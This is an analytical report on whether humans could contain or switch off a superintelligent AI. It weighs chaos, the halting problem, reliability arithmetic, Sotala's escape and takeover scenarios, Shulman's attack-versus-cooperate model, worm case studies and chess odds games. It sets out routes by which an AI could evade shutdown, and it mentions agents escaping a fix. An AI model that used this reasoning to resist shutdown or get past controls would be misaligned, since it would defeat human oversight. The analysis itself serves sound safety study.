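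The research group AI Impacts describes a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an error the width of an atom into one the width of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom, so its path can't be predicted beyond that point. Even a measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, so a superintelligent observer could predict the ball's path barely further than an intelligent one.

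Barak and Edelman look for a similar pattern in human careers, using test scores that Swedish men received on entering the army. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while those who became doctors had averaged 1.2. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly mattered most in running a large organisation, they argue, companies would recruit their leaders from the top 0.1% of such scores, and they don't. They conclude that an AI engineer would be worth more than an AI chief executive.

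The Swedish figures are weak evidence about superintelligence. They cover the normal human range, which is narrow compared with the gap the definition describes. They also reflect whom companies choose and pay, which depends on trust, connections and ambition as well as planning ability.

The point about chaos is much better, but it applies to some plans more than others. A good pinball player keeps the ball in play for a long time without predicting 12 bounces, by watching it and using the flippers when it comes near. A planner can likewise act, look at the result and plan again, so it can cope with events it could not have predicted, provided that it can observe them and still has time and means to respond. Chaos can disrupt every step of a scheme in which forty steps must go right over ten years, among people who react to each one, but it hardly affects a plan to copy files to another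 computer tomorrow. A system can also take into account that somebody may one day cut its power without making a long-range forecast.

Chaos also affects the defenders, whose own plans may run for years. Barak and Edelman respond that an AI system with long-term goals should be compared with human defenders who use many AI systems with short-term goals, for example to write software that is provably secure against intrusion. These short-term systems would do defined work that people could check, and would have no long-term plans of their own.

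The most useful idea in the essay is probably that people may face a superintelligence with better tools than they have now, since much of the argument against countermeasures assumes otherwise. The essay mentions a difficulty with this idea in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the strongest programs became much stronger, presumably because the human had nothing left to add. It is hard to say whether people would still add something in a contest over power stations and computer networks, but they would at least have the authority to grant access to them, which has no equivalent in chess.

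A reader commenting under the essay objects instead that an AI system needs only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so the essay would have to show that no such strategy exists. This asks too much, because if chaos makes most long schemes fail, the system's chances are lower even if they are not zero. But the reader is right that general limits on foresight do not rule out a short, robust plan.

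### How much power intelligence brings

In AI Impacts' list of counterarguments, Grace questions whether thinking better is enough to get one's way. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantages come from the intelligence of millions of other people, who stored up what they learned and passed it on. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it, and Grace sees no reason to expect much more from a single mind somewhat cleverer than his.

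She also looks for cases in which greater intelligence leads to control, and finds few. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, but this does not amount to domination. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also help in gaining control, and people could refuse to give these to an AI system. A planner with no bank account or legal standing has fewer ways around a power cut than a large company has, however well it plans.

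This argument challenges the view that intelligence beats everything else, although Grace limits it in several ways. She expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down and at coordinating with one another, the same things that made Bob richer than Alice. She also thinks the total amount of AI thinking matters. A few systems that together match von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems that together match a million present-day civilisations probably could. She concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern, but she cannot see how anybody becomes nearly certain of it.

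Her examples from human life also apply only partly to AI. Even the best human planner has to sleep and cannot run a thousand copies of himself. A widely used AI system might also gain many of the other advantages through ordinary use. Its owners might give it access to bank accounts and control of machinery because it is useful, and millions of users might come to trust it. The objection is therefore much stronger against an only moderately superhuman system that people closely control than against a superintelligence they have already put in charge of things.

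### "It would find a way"

A sceptic may hear the same answer to every proposed countermeasure, that a superintelligence would find a way around it. An answer that fits every countermeasure can't help anyone tell a strong one from a weak one, and no evidence could count against it.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a charge of this kind against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI systems will develop alien motives. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the matter, since their essay opens by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems, rather than for direct evidence from a superintelligence, which would be unreasonable to demand. Without such a theory, they argue, one can explain away any good behaviour. A colleague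 who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and the cookies alone don't rule this out, but nobody takes the idea seriously without a specific reason to suspect that colleague.

Haggstrom (2017) shows how easily either side can misuse demands of this sort. In a debate about whether people could ever build superintelligence, his opponents dismissed one proposed method, copying the structure of the human brain onto faster hardware, as soon as somebody mentioned a possible complication. He calls this attitude "vulgopopperianism", after Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability a test of science. He then imagines an equally stubborn person on the other side, who insists that if superintelligence is impossible there must be a concrete, insurmountable obstacle, and who believes superintelligence is possible until somebody identifies that obstacle.

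The dispute about the off switch has the same two sides. One demands the exact route by which the system would escape, and the other demands proof that no route exists. Both can repeat these demands indefinitely, but neither has given a reason to think escape is likely or unlikely.

The objection that the argument is unfalsifiable is sound against people who give the same answer about unplugging one server as about cutting the power to every data centre on Earth, because they are no longer estimating anything. It does not defeat the argument itself, which can give different odds for different obstacles. The system will probably find a way around an obstacle if it has many options and plenty of time, but probably won't if it has few options and little time. A commenter on *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* defends Bostrom's book against the same objection, but concedes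 that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold short-term predictions that came true. People who make claims about countermeasures should likewise be willing to say, before a test, which obstacles will hold.

Researchers could test the argument by giving successive AI models the same goal and putting the same barrier in their way, in a sealed environment. If newer models planned much better on other tasks but got past the barrier no more often, that would be evidence against the argument, because it would suggest that planning ability does not easily turn into ways around obstacles. A rising success rate would support the argument. The events of July 2026 provide one informal result. OpenAI's repair of a flaw held its agents back for less than a week, although cancelling the stolen credentials worked better.

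Grace suggests another kind of evidence by describing how the world would look if her doubts were right. Schemes slightly more complicated than today's would still work, but much more complicated ones would fail because the world is too uncertain. If advertisements became much better, people would soon become much better at resisting them. If companies gave AI systems real control over strategy for years and the systems did no better than good human managers, that would be a reason to doubt that much higher test scores mean much better performance in the real world.

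Good behaviour is harder to use as evidence. The argument that AI systems with long-term goals have a reason to resist being switched off also predicts that a very capable system would behave well until it could safely stop. If such a system left its off switch alone, even when it could easily disable it, that would fit both the argument and the opposing view, which is what Barnett and colleagues complain about. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying systems too weak to keep up a deception, or by finding out from a model's internal workings why it leaves the switch alone. Good behaviour in weak systems is evidence against the argument, but it becomes weaker evidence as the systems get better at recognising a test.

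Barnett and colleagues expect many such intermediate systems. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They argue that AI systems will also pass through a stage where they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that people will learn from the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers can test their methods on weaker systems, but say that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to win. The two sides disagree about how much we can infer about stronger systems from a countermeasure's success against weaker ones. Each test is a fair guide to the next system if capability rises in small steps, but may be a poor one after a large jump.

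### The argument from computability

The arguments so far are about likelihood, but *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) claims to prove that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because of a limit on what any computer can compute.

The limit is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It would run forever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and finish if the checker predicted that it would run forever. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.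 Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm. They suppose that somebody has written a perfect harm-checker, a program that takes any program R and any input D and says correctly whether running R on D will harm people. Then they use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T with an input I. It runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anybody.
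2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and afterwards carries out some harmful action.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T finishes, and otherwise does not.
4. Ask the harm-checker about HaltHarm. Its answer also tells us whether T finishes.

The harm-checker would thus decide the halting problem for every T and I. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this, so no perfect harm-checker exists. The paper defines containment as a control that blocks a program when it would harm people and allows it to run otherwise, which requires the harm-checker. It assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, and concludes that no algorithm can contain it in this sense.

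The reduction is valid, but it proves much less than the title suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about *every* program, but people can still be right about a particular one. Anybody can see that a program which prints "hello" and stops will stop. A better example is the paper's discussion of busy beavers, very simple machines that write the most symbols before they halt, among all machines with a given number of internal states. No general method can identify them. When the paper appeared, about 40 machines with five states had resisted every attempt to prove that they run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. But this took decades, for machines far simpler than any AI system, which supports the paper's claim that judging a superintelligence by inspecting its program would be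 extremely hard.

The theorem concerns a control that stops every harmful program and no harmless ones. People can also accept a control that stops some harmless programs because it blocks whatever it cannot show to be safe. Those mistakes cost money but hurt nobody. At the extreme, never running the system prevents all the harm it could do and requires no calculation. The paper acknowledges that complete isolation would work but objects that it gives up the system's benefits.

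Undecidability also depends on unlimited time. HaltHarm is hard to judge because T might finish after a minute or after a billion years. If people will cut the power after an hour, they only need to know whether T finishes within that hour, and they can find out by running T in isolation for an hour. Real AI systems interact with the world, so nobody could test their behaviour this neatly in advance, but that is a practical obstacle that the theorem doesn't address.

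The authors allow for some of this, saying that approximate methods could make errors very rare but never eliminate them. They mention formal verification, which engineers use in safety-critical jobs such as train scheduling to prove that a program has a desired property. They doubt that it can help with a superintelligence, because it works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. They also remark that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day.

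The smartphone example shows that the proof has little to do with intelligence. The proof applies to any machine that can run arbitrary programs, including an office computer, and would hold even if superintelligence were impossible. It is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises an automatic checker that guarantees zero risk from every possible AI system. But a person can use an off switch without such a guarantee and without predicting what the program would have done next. Whether a particular system can keep its electricity when people try to cut it off depends on cables, generators, copies and guards, not on the halting problem.

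## Estimating the odds when a plan has many routes

People can count cables, generators and copies, at least roughly. In this dispute, critics of the off switch count the ways around an obstacle, while their opponents look for something that all those ways need. Both use the arithmetic of reliability engineering, which estimates a system's chance of failing from the chances that its parts will fail.

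### Parts in series and in parallel

Parts are in series when the whole needs all of them, and in parallel when any one is enough. *Optimum number of single points of failure* gives the examples of a chain, which drops its load if one link breaks, and an eight-strand rope, which still has seven strands if one snaps.

The defender's six steps are in series, so we multiply their chances of success, and the whole series can be much less likely to succeed than its least reliable step. For parts in parallel, we multiply the chances of failure instead. If two pumps are each down one day in ten, both are down only one day in a hundred. Both calculations assume that the parts fail independently, so that one part's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

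A planner needs only one of its routes to work, although every step in that route must succeed. So it can be reasonable to say "it would find another way" even when each route looks unlikely to work.

Redundancy also has drawbacks. *Optimum number of single points of failure* notes that thicker struts make a bridge heavier, and beyond some point the extra weight makes a collapse more likely. It concludes that the best number of single points of failure is rarely zero. A planner that opens more routes also takes on more risk, because each stolen computer and each human helper gives somebody another chance to notice it.

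### Cut sets

Most real systems mix the two arrangements. Engineers draw these systems as fault trees. A fault tree has the failure of the whole system at the top and branches down to the part failures that could cause it. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024) dates the method to 1962 at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

The tree shows which combinations of basic failures make the whole system fail. *BFL* (2022), a paper on reasoning about fault trees, calls any such combination a cut set. A cut set is minimal if taking any failure out of it would let the system survive. The opposite notion is a minimal path set, a group of parts just large enough to keep the system running if all of them work.

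The commuter from the start of the report can take a train or a tram, which run off the same substation, or ride a bicycle. The minimal path sets are:

- the substation and the train
- the substation and the tram
- the bicycle.

There are two minimal cut sets:

- the substation and the bicycle
- the train, the tram and the bicycle.

To keep the commuter at home, someone has to disable everything in one of these cut sets. Disabling the substation alone doesn't work, because the commuter can still cycle. If the commuter sells the bicycle, the substation becomes a cut set by itself, or a single point of failure.

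Each of a planner's minimal path sets is a route to its goal, and each minimal cut set describes a countermeasure that would work. So people who say that a power cut would stop a superintelligence are claiming that the public electricity supply is a cut set by itself. Their critics need a reason to expect at least one path set that doesn't include that supply.

### What a shared dependency does to the odds

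Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has five independent routes to its goal and that people have an 80% chance of blocking each one. The chance that they block all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves about a 67% chance that at least one is open. With twenty routes, that chance rises to about 99%.

Now suppose that every route also needs the same resource, and that people have a 0.5 probability of cutting it off. The system succeeds only if it keeps that resource and has an open route, so its chances halve.

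| Independent routes | Chance that at least one is open | Chance of success with the shared dependency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% |
| 10 | 89% | 45% |
| 20 | 99% | 49% |

Adding routes can't raise the figures in the last column above 50%, because every route needs the shared dependency. In general, if people cut the dependency with probability c, the system's chance of success is at most 1 − c.

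A shared dependency also makes the defenders' job much easier. To hold twenty independent routes to an overall 10% chance of success, defenders would need about a 99.5% chance of blocking each one. If all twenty routes share a dependency, a 90% chance of cutting it is enough.

But a shared dependency puts a ceiling on the system's chance of success only if every route needs it. If three of the twenty routes can do without it, perhaps because they use a private supply, the system's chance of success rises from 49% to 74%. A sceptic who finds something that most routes need, such as the public power grid, has therefore not found a ceiling. The system may also build exceptions later, if it has time.

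### Why the routes may not be independent

The 99% for twenty routes is probably too high for a real system, because real routes are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people are well prepared and block each route with a probability of 99%, and a 50% chance that they are less prepared and block each with a probability of only 61%. The average chance of blocking any one route is still 80%. But the chance that at least one of the twenty is open falls to 59%, because when people are well prepared, they usually block all of them.

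The same effect helped the defenders in the earlier calculation about their six steps. When successes tend to occur together, whoever needs all of them is more likely to get them, and people need twenty successes to block twenty routes.

A thousand copies of an AI system, for example, may look like a thousand separate attempts, but they have the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy fails to suspect a tripwire, the others may well fail to suspect it too. Copies in different buildings still protect the system against the loss of any one building.

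Defenders have this problem too when they rely on several layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven AI safety techniques with seven ways they can fail, to see how much the failures overlap. It notes that if every technique failed under the same conditions, using all of them would give no more protection than using one.

### Sotala's disjunctive scenarios

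Kaj Sotala has made the most systematic attempt to list the routes. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he argues that several pathways could each lead to catastrophe, so people have to deal with all of them. He is responding to critics, who often say that AI catastrophe requires a long series of events and that preventing any one of them would avert it.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a risk conjunctive if the disaster needs several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. A disjunctive disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of its conditions.

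Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, sets out the alternatives as a menu. An AI system could gain its capabilities in four broad ways:

- One system improves very rapidly.
- Many systems together become much more capable.
- A system becomes good enough at one crucial thing, such as cyberwarfare or manipulating people, without being superintelligent in general.
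- People gradually hand over more and more of the running of society.

An AI could become autonomous in three ways. It might escape, its owners might release it for profit or because they trust it, or it might stay confined but be in control because nobody dares to overrule its advice. The scenarios also differ in whether there is one AI system or several, and in whether the advantage is big enough for world domination or big enough to kill ten million people or more.

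Picking one item from each part of this menu gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 48, combinations. Sotala turns four of them into short stories. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", several weak systems attack with little hope of success because each expects a rival to take over first. People stop every takeover, but only after the attacks have done catastrophic damage.

The 48 combinations are not independent routes, because they all need some form of autonomy. Preventing escape, deliberate release and undue deference would therefore block every one of them. These three form a cut set, but an awkward one, because security engineers can work on escape but can't stop a company's directors from releasing a system or its owners from doing whatever it recommends. Sotala also says that the ways of gaining power overlap and can reinforce one another, which is another reason not to multiply their probabilities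 as if they were independent.

The risk is also conjunctive at one level, where several conditions must all hold, and disjunctive at another, where any of many routes can satisfy one of those conditions. Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses a fault tree in which catastrophe requires both a superintelligence with a decisive advantage and a failure to make its actions safe. Sotala's chapter expands the capability condition into many alternatives. A critic therefore sees a list of requirements or a list of routes, depending on which level of the tree they examine. The earlier warnings about long lists apply to both kinds.

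### Trying again

A planner may also be able to try the same route more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s. If an attempt fails, people catch the planner with probability d, and it can't try again. Otherwise, it tries again from the same position.

Let E be the chance that it eventually succeeds. It can succeed at once, with probability s. Or it can fail without anybody catching it, with probability (1 − s)(1 − d), after which its chance is E again. This gives:

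E = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)E

and therefore:

E = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

The formula makes sense because undetected failures change nothing. The attempts end only when one succeeds or the planner is caught, and E is the share of those endings that are successes.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success (s = 0.2), the system eventually succeeds 33% of the time when people catch half its failures, but 83% of the time when they catch only one in twenty. In the second case it needs about four attempts on average. If people still caught one failure in twenty, stronger barriers that halved the chance of success per attempt to 10% would only lower the overall chance from 83% to 69%. Even a system with a 1% chance per attempt has a roughly even chance overall if people catch only 1% of its failures, although it would need about fifty attempts on average.

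It is often wrong to assume unlimited attempts. With s = 0.2 and d = 0.05, a system that has time for only three attempts succeeds 47% of the time, compared with 83% if attempts are unlimited. The chance of success may also change between attempts. It falls when people repair the weaknesses they notice, and it may rise if the planner learns from its failures. Catching the system may also not end its attempts, as OpenAI found with its agents in July 2026.

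The risk of capture can also deter a planner from trying at all. Sotala's full chapter, which came out in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), uses a simple model by Carl Shulman. If P is the probability that an attack succeeds and EU is how much the system values an outcome, it attacks when:

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation)

If the system values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 30, it attacks when it thinks its chance of success is above 30%. The system with s = 0.2 would attack if people caught half of its failures, because its eventual chance of success is 33%. It would not attack if they caught 90%, because its chance falls to 22%. But if it expected people to delete it next week, cooperation might be worth only 5 to it, and it would attack in either case.

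Sotala lists other things that would make an attack less attractive, including the risk of destroying infrastructure the system itself needs, such as the electricity supply. Relying on the same infrastructure as humans can therefore deter a system from attacking even if nobody cuts it off, though this deterrent weakens as automation reduces the system's need for human workers.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

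Additional routes often lie close to the one people have just closed. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, explains that when programmers forbid the option an AI system rates highest, the next-highest option is often a close variant that the ban just fails to cover.

The article's example is an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give them heroin. When the programmers forbid heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they forbid all the drugs on the official list, it starts to design a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs, it looks into paying people to administer them. Each ban works until the system becomes capable enough to think of something the ban doesn't cover.

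A real program did something similar in the early 1980s. Eurisko, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval war game and won a tournament with them. One of its tricks was to swap damaged warships with ships waiting in the rear, which the rules allowed but hardly anyone had tried. The organisers changed the rules for 1982. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

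According to Arbital, the problem arises only if the system is searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that it moves on to another option when people block the first. The domain also has to be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring options. In noughts and crosses, people can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square is almost the centre, but they can't rule out close substitutes in this way when dealing with chemicals or computer networks.

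A commenter objects that sensible developers would not give a system a goal with a growing list of exceptions, because that approach is obviously hopeless. That may be right about designing an AI system's goals, but it applies less to outside obstacles. A planner that wants to get past a blocked network connection will look for a similar connection no matter who designed its goals.

Close variants of a plan usually share dependencies, so they shouldn't count as independent routes, and defenders can block many of them with one broad countermeasure. A ban on giving people any drug, for example, covers both heroin and cocaine. Arbital therefore recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. On a computer network, that would mean allowing connections only to approved addresses, which is safer than blocking a list of forbidden ones but much less convenient.

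### Conficker

The Conficker worm showed how quickly a list of blocked domain names can become unmanageable. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, the infected machines all generated the same new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The people behind the worm could generate the list too and needed to register only one name, so defenders had to get to all 250 first.

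For a while they did. According to Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), one company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 of the names a day at its own expense by January 2009. Microsoft, security firms and the registries that manage endings such as .com then formed a group to block the names together. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system and employed Piscitello, helped bring in registries abroad.

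On 20 February the group learned of a new version that, from 1 April, would choose from more than 50,000 names a day, under 110 endings instead of the original five. The attackers had to make a small change to their program, while the defenders had to win over registries around the world, some of which refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello concludes that blocking names this way "does not scale".

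Suppose defenders have a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each name, independently of the others. They would block all 250 names on 78% of days, but with 50,000 names they would miss about 50 a day. The actual effort seems to have gone better. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the defenders had less than three weeks to prepare for the larger list and still blocked names with considerable success. Most of those interviewed thought they had kept the worm's author from gaining control of the infected machines.

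A likely reason is that the names were not independent. Each registry could block all the names under its own ending, so the defenders had to deal with about 110 organisations instead of 50,000 separate obstacles. All the names also depended on the domain name system, whose managers were willing to help.

The malware's developers removed its dependence on domain names too. The February version let infected computers pass updates directly to one another, and a version released in April relied on this entirely. Nearly a million machines had moved to the February version despite the blocking. In October 2009, about seven million computers were still infected with one version or another, because the countermeasure could not clean them.

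The Conficker case partly supports both sides. The worm's creators got around the obstacle, as critics of the off switch would expect, but the shared dependency delayed them for some months. It is hard to judge how much that delay helped, because nobody established what they wanted the machines for. It would also be harder for an AI system to spread this way, because a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and needs much more powerful machines, whereas a worm may take up a few megabytes and run on an ordinary office computer.

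### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry worm began encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It had a single point of failure, which somebody found within hours. The worm reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, including many in the British health service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who was on holiday that week, obtained a copy of the worm, saw that it tried to contact an unregistered domain name, and registered the name himself. He explains in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) that he routinely registered such names to track infections, several thousand of them in the past year. A colleague at first told him that he had set off the encryption, but he had stopped it, because the worm shut itself down whenever it got an answer from that address.

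Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sealed test system that answers every request, so a reply from a non-existent address would indicate that the worm was in one. But the worm always checked the same address, so registering that address made every copy behave as if it were in a test system.

Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers register the addresses that malware contacts so often that someone was bound to register this one, so the discovery took less luck than it may seem. Defenders with good habits can find a flaw they don't know exists. But the flaw has to be there, and a planner that checked its own program for single points of failure would probably have removed this one.

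Other people soon tried to. On 14 May a version with a slightly different address appeared, and Matt Suiche (2017) registered that address. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that another version, with another address, appeared the next day. These were near variants in Arbital's sense, and each still had the original's weakness, so the same countermeasure worked again.

In *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie examined 2,725 altered versions of WannaCry that security software had collected in late 2018. All of them bypassed the check and spread without hindrance, but they encrypted nothing because the part of the file meant to do the damage was corrupt. The changes looked like the work of people editing the finished program without its source code.

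The original worm also remained on machines that nobody had repaired. Jamie Hankins, who had registered the address with Hutchins, said the address prevented about 60 million attempts to encrypt a computer in June 2019 alone. That protection lasts only while somebody keeps the address running.

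## How far skill makes up for a handicap: evidence from chess and Go

The people who wrote Conficker and WannaCry were probably not much cleverer than the people who fought them, so we can't learn much from either worm about a planner far more capable than its opponents. Chess programs are such planners, at least in chess, and their skill can be measured with odds games, in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing. If the two sides score equally when the stronger player starts without a rook, the difference in skill is worth a rook.

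### An amateur with an extra queen

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes a series of odds games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. Titotal puts his own Elo rating at about 1100 and the program's at 3549. On equal terms, the standard formula gives him one win in about 1.3 million games, and he suspects his real chances are worse.

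When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about 90% of the games and lost the rest. He left nothing undefended and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so he began with 39 points against 30. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, and his advantage grows from 30% to 50%. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

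Smaller handicaps helped him much less. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two of the four games he describes. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before he drew one, and he needed about 30 more games to get his only win, a success rate of about 2%. He explains that a rook starts in the corner and matters mostly at the end of the game, so he played the opening on nearly equal terms. By the time his extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

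These samples are small, so two wins in four games are compatible with a true success rate below 10% or above 90%. But the difference in results between a missing rook and a missing queen is too large to be luck.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He argued that the details of the fight hardly matter, because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. Titotal replied that he can beat a grandmaster if he has an extra queen, and concluded that a large enough advantage in resources will defeat any level of skill. He doesn't claim to know what would be equivalent to a queen in a real conflict. Having 30% more people would be far from enough, since generals have often beaten larger armies. But a rogue AI that people caught early might face all the world's armies while still depending on people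 for electricity.

The weaker side also has to know how to use its advantage. Titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident anyway. People have an enormous material advantage over any AI system today, but the officials and analysts in RAND's exercise did not know which machines to switch off first, so, like weaker chess players, they would get less out of their advantage.

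### A program trained to give odds

Stockfish was not designed to play at a handicap. It chooses its moves by assuming that its opponent will find nearly the best reply. When it starts a queen down, it therefore evaluates almost every line as lost, and does little to favor positions that would confuse a human over ones that a human could win easily.

Since 2024, volunteers have adapted another program, the open-source Leela Chess Zero, to exploit human mistakes. Ordinary Leela is slightly weaker than Stockfish on equal terms. It lost six finals in a row to Stockfish in a championship for chess programs, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in each, according to the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026).

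Leela's developers began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program assume a weaker opponent. With this setting, Leela got strong results when it started without a knight. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler records that it had scored 505 points from 551 such games at blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. But it played worse when more pieces were removed at the start. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* says the program seemed to play as if its missing bishops were still on the board, and neglected the pawns they would have protected.

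The developers then trained new neural networks specifically for odds games. In a thread that Kaufman began, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he and another developer explain the method:

1. Leela plays with pieces missing against a network that imitates human players.
2. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns odds play for one side and human replies for the other.
3. After some 100,000 to 500,000 games, the new network can look for moves that a human would probably answer badly.
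4. During a game, a further setting keeps the program's forecast of the opponent's replies human, so that it does not give up on a trap merely because a perfect opponent would avoid it.

If the program searches long enough, it still finds the replies that defeat its own traps and stops setting them. The developers regard this as a fault to correct, which is unusual in chess programming.

The resulting style looks eccentric. Leela avoids exchanges even when this worsens its position, and steers for pawn structures that people rarely see. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Someone who chooses at random can't be exploited, but doesn't exploit an opponent who always plays rock. Switching to paper wins until the opponent notices and switches to scissors. A very strong opponent could likewise punish Leela's odd retreats.

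Some of this would be good play against anybody. Kaufman points out that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, so the side with less material should avoid even exchanges. titotal's strategy follows the same reasoning for the side with more material, which should seek them.

In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, the world's second-ranked player according to The Spectator, played 16 blitz games against the version of Leela that starts without a knight. He had three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. He won the first game, drew two and lost 13, so Leela won the match 14–2. His score of 12.5% was better than the 4% that members of the world's top 50 had scored in 80 earlier games against the same version, as Kaufman reported in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Titotal had found a grandmaster who won 80% of his games with the same advantage against Komodo, another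 top program, though the time limits may have differed.

Nakamura then played with an extra rook and still lost, 9.5 to 4.5. With an extra queen, in even faster games, he drew (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025).

Leela without its queen performs at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. Titotal's online rating for longer games was 1600, which by the rating formula gives him an expected score of about 9% against an opponent rated 2000. The rating scales may not match exactly, but titotal, who beat Stockfish with an extra queen, would probably have lost to Leela with the same advantage. His experiment measured how much one program could do with a handicap, and programs that use other methods of training and search could do far more.

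### What time is worth

In the discussion under Kaufman's *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), a chess programmer objects to the Nakamura match because players blunder more in blitz, and asks for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replies that strong players seldom accept long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect when people have time to consult a computer. But he agrees that Leela's ratings would fall by several hundred points in longer games.

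A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 tested how far a chess engine's skill could make up for a handicap. Nineteen strong human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. The engine, Leela, replied at blitz speed from a home computer that was playing up to 12 games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in the 31 games Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew eight and lost five. The humans' average rating in those games was 2166, around master level. In an analysis of the games with Stockfish, another chess engine, every human winner had an accuracy of at least 97%, and some players had lost with 92%.

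Stronger players did better in slow games. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led Leela 4–3 at knight odds with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match (forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025).

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes the newest results, from a prize challenge in March 2026. Leela gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights. At three minutes a game, it scored over 86% in about 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman, who organised the challenge, gave the players an extra second per move. In more than 400 further games, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Xiong lost on his first day, and said he had benefited from playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds version.

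The table gives the developers' estimates of the rating a human needs for an even score, based on these events and other online games.

| Leela gives up | Human's time | Rating for an even score |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | about 2600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | about 2400 |
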